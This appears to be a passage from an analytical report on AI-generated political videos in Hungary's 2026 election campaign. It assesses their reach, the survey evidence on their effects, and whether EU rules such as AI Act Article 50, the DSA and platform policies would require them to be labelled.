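|---|---|---|---|
| Not Our War | 379 | 16 January to 7 March | Realistic war scenes |
| Not Our Way | 112 | 27 February to 7 April | Realistic war scenes, several of them identical to those of Not Our War |
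| Dog Adventures (*Kutyakalandok*) | 121 | 20 February to 10 April | Cartoons for the candidate of the Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP) and against TISZA's |
| For a Clean Future! (*Tiszta Jövőt!*) | 50 | 18 February to 9 April | Realistic videos of the DK and TISZA candidates, in DK's colours and style |

Dog Adventures shows how a page could keep advertising despite repeated ad removals. Its operators often ran several ads for the same video at once, up to 17 at the peak. In 111 of 116 cases, they replaced an ad that had ended with another for the same video that day or the next. Meta eventually classified all 121 ads as political, yet the campaign lasted 50 days. The replacements were not necessarily all responses to removals, because Meta's archive often does not show whether Meta stopped an ad or it expired.

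Nobody has identified the people behind any of the four pages. The evidence connecting Not Our War to Fidesz is circumstantial. Fidelitas, the party's youth organisation, had used the page's name as the slogan of a petition against conscription, and one of the page's later videos ended with the same words as Fidesz's execution video. Lakmusz noticed that the page's followers included István Mohácsy, the president of Fidelitas, and Marianna Márky, a Fidesz county councillor who was helping Tuzson's campaign. Márky also shared and commented on the page's first video. Lakmusz found no official tie to Tuzson or the party.

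The other two pages posed as supporters of small opposition parties. MKKP, like the DK candidate, denied any involvement. Voltsichina and colleagues think Dog Adventures was most likely meant to split the opposition vote, since the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. They do not claim that the four pages had a common origin. If the pages were meant to save Tuzson, they failed, because TISZA won the constituency, but he might have lost by more without them. Comparing his losses with those of Fidesz candidates in similar districts would be a better test of the pages' effect than the result alone.

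### Plays and people

NEM's Santa Claus video had 17 million plays, counting repeat plays by the same user. That is about twice the number of Hungary's 8.1 million registered voters. According to the Meta data that Demény and colleagues used, seven ads between 23 December and 1 January brought the video to at least 1.9 million unique users, a little less than a quarter of the electorate. Meta classified the ads as political only after the campaign had finished.

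Dividing the plays by the 1.9 million users gives about nine plays per user, but this is not a real average. The 1.9 million is a minimum and covers only the advertising, while the plays also include those by people who came across the video in other ways. The audience was therefore larger than 1.9 million by an unknown amount. A play also does not mean that anyone watched to the end.

The 28 million plays of NEM's cartoon also don't measure how many people saw it. Each of its six ads reached between 600,000 and one million users. Their combined audience could have been anywhere from about one million, if they reached largely the same people, to several million, if there was no overlap. Either would be a large audience for a political video in a country of fewer than ten million people.

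Hunyadi and colleagues believe that advertising was decisive for these numbers. They note that the one AI-generated video NEM did not promote had only 28,000 views, compared with 121,000 for the least watched of the eight it did promote. A single unpromoted video is limited evidence, and NEM may have chosen not to promote it because it was weak. Still, five of the eight promoted videos had more than seven million views each, a difference that is hard to explain by quality alone.

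### The March 2026 survey

Political Capital commissioned the polling company Medián to ask voters about the videos. Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March 2026 and weighted the answers by gender, age, education and type of settlement to match the census. The margin of error is about three percentage points for the whole population and larger for supporters of a single party.

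Of the respondents, 73% said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-generated or AI-manipulated. The share was 88% among TISZA supporters and 53% among Fidesz supporters. It was also higher among younger and better-educated people. Of those who had noticed such videos, 71% saw them at least "fairly often", and 52% had been unsure at least once whether a video was real.

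The question measured whether respondents had noticed AI videos, which is different from whether they had seen any. Anyone who believed the fake pension speech would not have counted it as an AI video, while anyone who wrongly suspected a genuine recording would have counted that. The gap between the parties may therefore mean that Fidesz supporters saw fewer of these videos, recognised fewer of them, or both. Fidesz supporters also rated their own ability to spot AI videos at 3.2 out of five, compared with more than four among TISZA supporters, which fits the second explanation. Demény and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they discuss age and education. *Why state sponsored disinformation can fail*, Political Capital's July 2026 study of the election, drops this caution and reports that 73% of "social media users" had encountered such content.

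The survey also found that 37% had once believed a video was real and later learned that it was AI-generated or manipulated, but it is unclear which group this percentage refers to. The main text of the English edition and the Hungarian edition by Demény and colleagues give it as a share of "respondents", while the July study gives it as a share of those who had encountered such videos. The share of Hungarian adults who knew they had been fooled would be 37% on the first reading and about 27% on the second.

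The July study also describes "another 52%" as uncertain, which implies that they were different people from the 37%. Nothing in the published results supports this, and many people had probably had both experiences. The 37% also excludes anyone who was fooled and never found out. The institute reports the finding as being about "a video", so some respondents may have been thinking of one unrelated to the campaign.

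Demény and colleagues also conclude that people overestimate their ability to recognise AI-generated videos. In the survey, 63% said they could recognise them, while only 14% thought the average user could. These answers are hard to reconcile, but Medián did not test respondents with actual videos, so people may overrate themselves, underrate others, or both.

Nine in ten respondents called the use of AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable, and only 3% found it even somewhat acceptable. Many Fidesz voters must therefore have disapproved of a method that their party used more than any other party did.

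### Did the videos work?

Political Capital's assessments of the effect of AI-generated content on the election have varied. Two days before the vote, Demény and colleagues wrote that the survey had confirmed a "massive" impact on the campaign. The Hungarian edition describes the impact as significant. After the election, Krekó, Demény and colleagues wrote in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that AI-driven manipulation had been "only partially successful" in swaying public opinion. By July, the institute thought that the videos had mainly reinforced existing loyalties and might even have made some Fidesz voters more sceptical.

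These statements are partly about different things. The survey supports a large impact in the sense that most people noticed the videos and many felt unsure about them. It contains no evidence about the videos' effect on votes. It did not establish which videos a person had seen or what that person thought beforehand. TISZA supporters were much more likely to have noticed AI videos, but this does not show that Fidesz's videos turned people into TISZA supporters.

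On 12 April TISZA won 55.8% of the domestic list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, won 36.3% and 52 seats, and Our Homeland won 5.9% and six. In its April analysis, Political Capital took Fidesz's 36% as a sign that its campaign "had a significant impact". But Fidesz could have received the same share whether the campaign gained it votes, cost it votes or made no difference. The party had governed for 16 years and already had loyal supporters before AI videos of Péter Magyar appeared.

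The institute's July study attributes the defeat to several causes, most of which have little to do with AI:

- Magyar was a credible alternative. By June 2025, 53% of people considered him competent to be prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán.
- Fidesz campaigned on fear of war, while TISZA talked about living standards, corruption and public services.
- Magyar attracted more attention online with less material. In the last week, his Facebook posts drew about 50% more interactions than Orbán's, although he posted less.
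- The advertising ban took away much of Fidesz's paid reach, and its ways around the ban did not make up for the loss.
- Magyar, journalists and researchers warned voters about smears and Russian influence operations before they happened.
- Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials damaged Fidesz's claim to defend national sovereignty.
- Party leaders believed their own propaganda, with help from friendly pollsters who continued to show Fidesz ahead.

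The study's remaining explanation is that AI-driven fearmongering had reached "saturation". Although the study concentrates on communication, the institute says that economic hardship, corruption and poor public services were not secondary. It does not estimate how much any of these causes contributed. In the chapter on AI, the institute argues that Fidesz's campaign did not fail for lack of reach, but in the next chapter it treats lost reach as an important disadvantage.

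The best evidence for saturation comes from surveys of what people believed. *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports that 62% of respondents in the March survey rejected the claim that Ukraine, with help from the EU and NATO, was trying to draw Hungary into the war. Among Fidesz voters, 78% accepted it. Undecided voters rejected it by 53% to 23%. Most people were also unconvinced that foreign powers control the opposition, the theme of the videos with von der Leyen. Surveys by the research institute Policy Solutions found that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

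The videos therefore probably did not persuade a large part of the public. They may still have had a smaller effect, such as getting existing supporters to vote, and the March survey cannot rule this out because it was conducted only once. The survey also cannot separate the effect of the videos from that of the billboards, state television and national consultation that the government used to spread the same message. Ministers also still used conventional editing. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) describes how, in February, foreign minister Péter Szijjártó joined two separate sentences by NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, so that Rutte seemed to promise troops for Ukraine immediately.

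The videos may also have helped the other side. Baltic News' *Study* reports an analysis by Repsense, which measures how quickly and widely narratives spread online. In every case it documented, including the execution video, the response exposing or criticising the operation scored higher than the operation. This fits the institute's view that the public had learned to resist such material. But a rebuttal can spread widely among people who already agree with it, so the scores are not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

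To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the videos, or show the same message to randomly chosen groups with and without AI-generated images. Demény and colleagues cite experimental research, including Clark and Lewandowsky's work on deepfakes that continue to influence viewers despite a warning. Such experiments can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it was in Hungary.

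### The Slovak recording

Demény and colleagues similarly think a deepfake may have mattered more in Slovakia because the race was closer. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, during the legally required pause in campaigning, a fake audio recording began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with the journalist Monika Tódová about buying votes from the Roma minority. The pause limited how far parties and the media could respond.

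Two polls in the week before the vote had put Robert Fico's party, Smer, ahead of Progressive Slovakia by 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Smer won by 4.9 points, with 22.9% to 18%. The English edition says that the recording's impact was "visible in the results". The Hungarian edition says only that the recording presumably played a part, and Krekó and colleagues later wrote that it "might have had an impact".

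The weaker wording is right. The lead was 3.4 to 4.4 points larger than in the polls, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about four points on the gap between two parties of this size. Two polls are less likely to both miss by that much through chance alone, but pollsters can make the same mistake, and voters can change their minds in the last days for many reasons. The timing makes an effect plausible but does not show how many votes moved, if any.

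Comparing polls with results is a poor way to measure a deepfake's effect, as the study's Irish example shows. Three days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Demény and colleagues link the video to a fall in her poll support from 44% to 40%. She then won 63% of first-preference votes. Treating the difference between the last poll and the result as the deepfake's effect would imply that it raised her support by 23 points.

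## Labelling and regulation

Political Capital's proposals for regulation changed with the campaigns it studied. In 2024 it mainly wanted to limit funding for false claims. By 2026 it also wanted viewers to know which videos and images were AI-generated.

### The proposals of July 2024

*Disinformation blitz*, by Demény and colleagues, addresses most of its recommendations to the large platforms. It calls on them to work more closely with fact-checkers, build fact-checks into their algorithms and let users appeal against moderation decisions. It also recommends that they publish the exact amount spent on political advertising and try to find out who really paid, because a company with no other business can hide the source of the money.

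Meta already banned ads containing claims that fact-checkers had debunked, but it exempted politicians for the sake of free speech. Demény and colleagues wanted to end advertising for any political content proven to contain disinformation. They also proposed a combined spending limit for advertisers who promoted the same messages. This would have prevented Fidesz from gaining extra room to spend by leaving most of its attacks to Megafon, but enforcing it would have required someone to decide when two messages were the same.

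The recommendations did not include AI labelling. The last one was for public discussion and education about the fear that the "war or peace" campaign had caused, especially among minors.

The advertising ban of autumn 2025 went further than anything the institute had asked for. It made a joint spending limit largely unnecessary but left researchers with less data on spending.

### The law during the 2026 campaign

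When Demény and colleagues reviewed the law in April 2026, Hungary did not require anyone to label AI-generated content. Media companies' duty to inform the public accurately did not include labelling. Hungarian law generally applies according to the harm a person causes, not the tool used, so the ordinary rules on defamation, personal data and human dignity also cover AI-generated videos.

The main exception is Section 226/A of the Criminal Code, which covers defamatory false recordings. The pension video seems close to the kind of case that section was written for.

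Demény and colleagues mainly criticise these remedies for coming too late, since a video can reach millions of people long before a court rules. The remedies also require a victim. Fidesz's execution video showed invented people, so nobody could claim that it had damaged their reputation.

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, applied only in part. Since February 2025 it had banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Demény and colleagues do not argue that any campaign video broke this ban. A regulator would have had to prove that the technique changed behaviour, and there is little evidence that the videos did.

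### What Article 50 now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate transparency rules for the companies that supply AI systems and for those who use them. Most of these rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, almost four months after the election.

The provider of an AI system, such as a company offering a video generator, must put a machine-readable mark in the system's output. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system for more than private purposes, must tell viewers when the result is a deepfake. The provider's mark does not count as a label because viewers cannot see it.

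The EU amended the AI Act in July through Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Newer systems had no grace period.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which content needs a label. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They interpret "deepfake" more broadly than most people would. The content has to look authentic or truthful when it is not, but the people and events in it need not be real, as long as they could plausibly exist.

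None of the videos from the 2026 campaign needs a label now, because the duty does not extend to deepfakes made before 2 August. But applying the guidelines to them gives an idea of what would happen in the next campaign:

- **The pension speech** would need a label. One of the Commission's own examples of a deepfake is an AI-generated video of someone resembling a politician who gives a speech to an audience.
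- **The execution scene and Ellenszél's interviews** would probably need one too, because they showed realistic people in plausible situations.
- **The phone call between von der Leyen and Magyar** might qualify for a lighter rule for satire and fiction. Its publisher would still have to disclose the use of AI, but could do so in a way that did not spoil the work.
- **NEM's cartoon** would probably need no label. The Commission does not count a video of mice arguing about cheese as a deepfake, and a fox warning other animals about a property tax is not very different.

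The most watched video in Political Capital's catalogue would therefore probably have stayed unlabelled.

The guidelines would also weaken two of the defences that the government's side used. The duty applies whether or not a publisher intends to deceive. It also applies even if most people can see that a video is artificial. If children, older people or people who know little about AI are likely to see the video, the publisher has to consider whether they would be misled.

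A label must also be easy to notice when someone first sees the content. The words "AI-generated video" shown on screen in Gergely Gulyás's clip would meet that standard. The label on Balázs Orbán's video of a TISZA activist probably would not, because Telex could see it only in Facebook's mobile app. Viktor Orbán's note about the phone call is harder to judge, because it was not in the video itself.

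### Who could avoid the duty

The duty to label falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system, which could be a problem in a country where parties campaign through proxies. In an example given by the European Commission, a company that orders an advertisement from an agency but does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A party that ordered a video on the same terms could argue that only the agency had to label it.

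People who only pass on someone else's video are not deployers either. The state broadcaster would not have broken Article 50 by showing part of a NEM video without explanation, although other media rules might have applied. The Commission encourages distributors to keep existing labels and help viewers recognise AI-generated content, but the AI Act does not require them to.

Private individuals are exempt, even if they post their deepfakes on social media, unless they act on behalf of an organisation. This distinction could be hard to apply to Fight Club, a private Facebook group that Viktor Orbán launched. Political Capital put its membership at about 60,000 and reported that Fidesz politicians and influencers directed members to support particular posts. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a member had made a deepfake alone, and was therefore exempt, or had made it on the party's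 instructions.

AI-generated text on a matter of public interest also needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking, not just a quick look at the grammar. For something like the false 600-page TISZA programme, the duty to label would fall on whoever used AI to write it, not on a newspaper that only reported on it.

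The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two limits applies. Such fines are a serious threat even to a camp with Fidesz's advertising budget. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. According to Demény and colleagues, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority is responsible in Hungary. It would still have to find out who made the video, which nobody has managed to do for Not Our War.

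### Are video generators high-risk systems?

The AI Act has much stricter rules for systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote, which it classes as high-risk. Providers must have these systems assessed before use and meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Demény and colleagues mention this category prominently, which may suggest that it covers the tools used to make the Hungarian videos.

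The definition probably does not cover most video generators, because it depends on what a system is intended for, and companies sell these tools for many purposes, from advertising to birthday greetings. Some providers also reject political uses. Demény and colleagues note that OpenAI's usage policy lists political campaigning as a misuse of its services. It would be odd to say a tool is intended to influence elections when its provider forbids that use.

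A tool that a party built to produce campaign videos would be a much clearer case. The European Commission also says that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generator, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A party that did this for a campaign might have to follow the high-risk rules. But the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 say only that a system covered by that article can also be high-risk. They do not discuss parties that use an ordinary generator to make attack videos.

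The question has no immediate practical effect because the July amendment postponed the rules for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin reports. The rules should apply before the 2029 European Parliament election.

### What platforms have to do

A platform that only hosts a deepfake is neither its provider nor its deployer, so the AI Act imposes few obligations on Facebook when NEM uploads a video. Platforms' duties come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks to elections.

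The DSA lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures platforms can take. This measure applies to material made with any tool, so a platform could in principle also mark conventional edits, which Article 50 does not cover, such as the 2024 clip of Gyurcsány talking about weapons. But a platform can choose other measures instead if they reduce the risk effectively.

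The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation also asks services that operate AI systems and spread AI-generated content to warn users and look for such content themselves. Demény and colleagues point out that these particular steps are not mandatory. In practice, much depends on the platforms' own policies, which differ considerably:

| Platform | Policy as of April 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
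| TikTok | Bans misleading AI-generated content, including content that misrepresents what a public figure did; creators must label realistic AI content | The boundary of the banned category is unclear |
| YouTube | Creators must disclose AI content when they upload it; YouTube removes videos that misrepresent a candidate or event, even with a label | Removal can depend on a risk of "egregious harm", which the policy does not clearly separate from ordinary harm |
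| Facebook and Instagram | Meta adds an "AI info" label when it detects standard technical signals or the user discloses the use of AI | Investigations suggest that most AI-generated content had no label |

The same video could therefore stay on Facebook with a label but be removed from YouTube. Demény and colleagues found it unclear how strictly any of the platforms enforced their rules.

The EU's new Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content does not fill this gap. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with Article 50. It has one section for providers and another for deployers, but no separate section for services that distribute deepfakes. Demény and colleagues had criticised the second draft for leaving out these services.

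By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the providers' section. Businesses, media outlets and public bodies signed the deployers' section. Its signatories included IVSZ, an association of Hungarian digital companies, but no Hungarian political party.

*Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, by Meta's vice-president for European public policy (Reinisch, 2026), presents the decision as a continuation of the labelling policy the company announced in February 2024. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reports that Meta also warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people". The company has an interest in fewer obligations, but the concern is reasonable because people may stop noticing a label that appears on everything.

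### The proposals of 2026

Demény and colleagues' recommendations of April 2026 go further than the law in several respects.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Monitor the political accounts with the most followers, at least during campaigns, and make sure their AI content has labels | The DSA requires large platforms to reduce risks but does not prescribe this method |
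| Platforms | Refuse advertising and monetisation for deepfakes unless they are labelled and clearly harmless | Meta and Google ban political ads, but some get through |
| AI providers | Use marks that work across platforms, let users add marks or labels, and support detectors that can identify AI content | Article 50 requires providers to make their output marked and detectable |
| EU institutions | Require distributors to identify AI content, and introduce stricter labelling duties for technology companies | The Commission's guidelines encourage distributors to help, but the AI Act does not oblige them |
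| Politicians and other creators | Avoid harmful AI content, label all other AI content and check for labels before sharing videos | Article 50 covers deepfakes and some texts, and generally not people who only share them |

Some of the study's advice to AI providers relies on optional measures in the second draft of the code of practice. Demény and colleagues date this draft to both 5 March and 5 May 2026. The May date cannot be right, because the study was published on 10 April, and its footnote gives the March date for the Commission's page. Political Capital's Hungarian edition omits the May date.

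Monitoring the largest political accounts is practical. Meta's filters often failed to identify videos as political, but this is much less of a problem when the account belongs to a party leader. The Hungarian edition explicitly includes proxy organisations, so NEM would be covered. However, selecting accounts by follower count would miss pages like Not Our War, which relied on advertising, so platforms would need to monitor advertisers as well.

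Demény and colleagues advise politicians to label all AI-generated content, however small the manipulated part and whatever its purpose. This is stricter than it needs to be. A politician who used AI to remove background noise from a speech might need the same label as one who used it to fabricate a whole speech. The European Commission exempts small changes of this kind when they do not affect how people judge the content. That seems a better rule, even if it leaves more room for argument.

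In their post-election article for EDMO, Krekó and colleagues placed more weight on intent. They accepted that generative AI was becoming an ordinary campaign tool and wanted regulators to concentrate on harmful uses, especially deepfakes that show opponents without their consent and mislead voters about what those opponents said or planned. They still advised politicians to label all AI-generated content, which is compatible with this focus if tougher measures apply only to deceptive content.

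Intent can be difficult to prove, as Krekó and colleagues acknowledge. The cardboard-figure video would be one of the easier cases, because the Fidesz parliamentary group posted it without the talk-show host's warning. A regulator would have no such evidence for most videos. This may be a good reason for the EU's labelling duty not to depend on intent.

Krekó and colleagues also recommend a code of conduct like the one in Italy, where the fact-checking organisation Facta proposed rules on deepfakes in campaigns and the political parties eventually signed them. Hungarian voters might reward parties for signing such a code, because 90% of them reject AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics. But a code binds only those who sign it, so it would do little about proxies unless parties also took responsibility for them, and nothing about anonymous pages.

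### How much labels can achieve

The main evidence against relying on labels is Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). Demény and colleagues relate the videos' lasting influence to older research on corrections. Once people have used a false claim to make sense of events, correcting it often does not fully remove its influence.

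Demény and colleagues do not report how strong the remaining influence was, or how it compared with the influence of a deepfake without a warning. This comparison matters more for policy than the fact that some influence remains. A label would be well worth requiring if it removed half of a video's effect, but if it removed almost none, it might mainly protect the publisher, who could point to it when anyone complained.

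Warnings can also make people doubt genuine recordings. Demény and colleagues cite research by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2021) suggesting that greater awareness of deepfakes often makes people more sceptical of all media without helping them recognise fakes. Politicians can exploit this by dismissing real evidence as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". The leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials might have hurt Fidesz less if voters had assumed that any recording could be fake.

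Labels can prevent false beliefs about whether an event took place, though they cannot counter an insinuation like the one in the phone-call video. They also make enforcement simpler. To act on a missing label, an authority has to show that AI made the video and that it could pass for real, but it does not have to decide whether TISZA planned to cut pensions. Machine-readable marks could also help platforms and researchers find AI-generated videos, if publishers leave the marks in place.

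### Free speech and satire

Removing such videos or refusing to advertise them would go further than labelling, but somebody would then have to decide which political claims people may make. A labelling duty mostly avoids this problem. Meta cited free speech as its reason for exempting politicians from its rules on debunked ads. State control over such decisions would be especially risky in Hungary, where, in Political Capital's view, the previous government had tried to silence its critics.

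Satire is the hardest content to label. Mocking politicians by putting them in invented scenes is an old form of political criticism, and a large warning can ruin the joke. The European Commission therefore allows a less intrusive disclosure, but only if it is clear to the audience that the work is satirical or fictional. Otherwise the normal rule applies, so NEM's conscription video would probably need an ordinary label.

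A label does not make an unlawful video lawful. People shown in a deepfake can still rely on their rights to their image, voice and reputation.

Krekó and colleagues suggest a stronger protection, which they attribute to Denmark. They describe the Danish rules as requiring standard labels and the explicit consent of any identifiable person depicted in AI-generated content, with content removed if that consent is missing. If this description is accurate, the consent requirement is much more restrictive than labelling. Magyar could have had the phone-call video removed despite Orbán's disclosure. Without an exception for satire, Orbán could also have had any AI-generated video that made fun of him removed.
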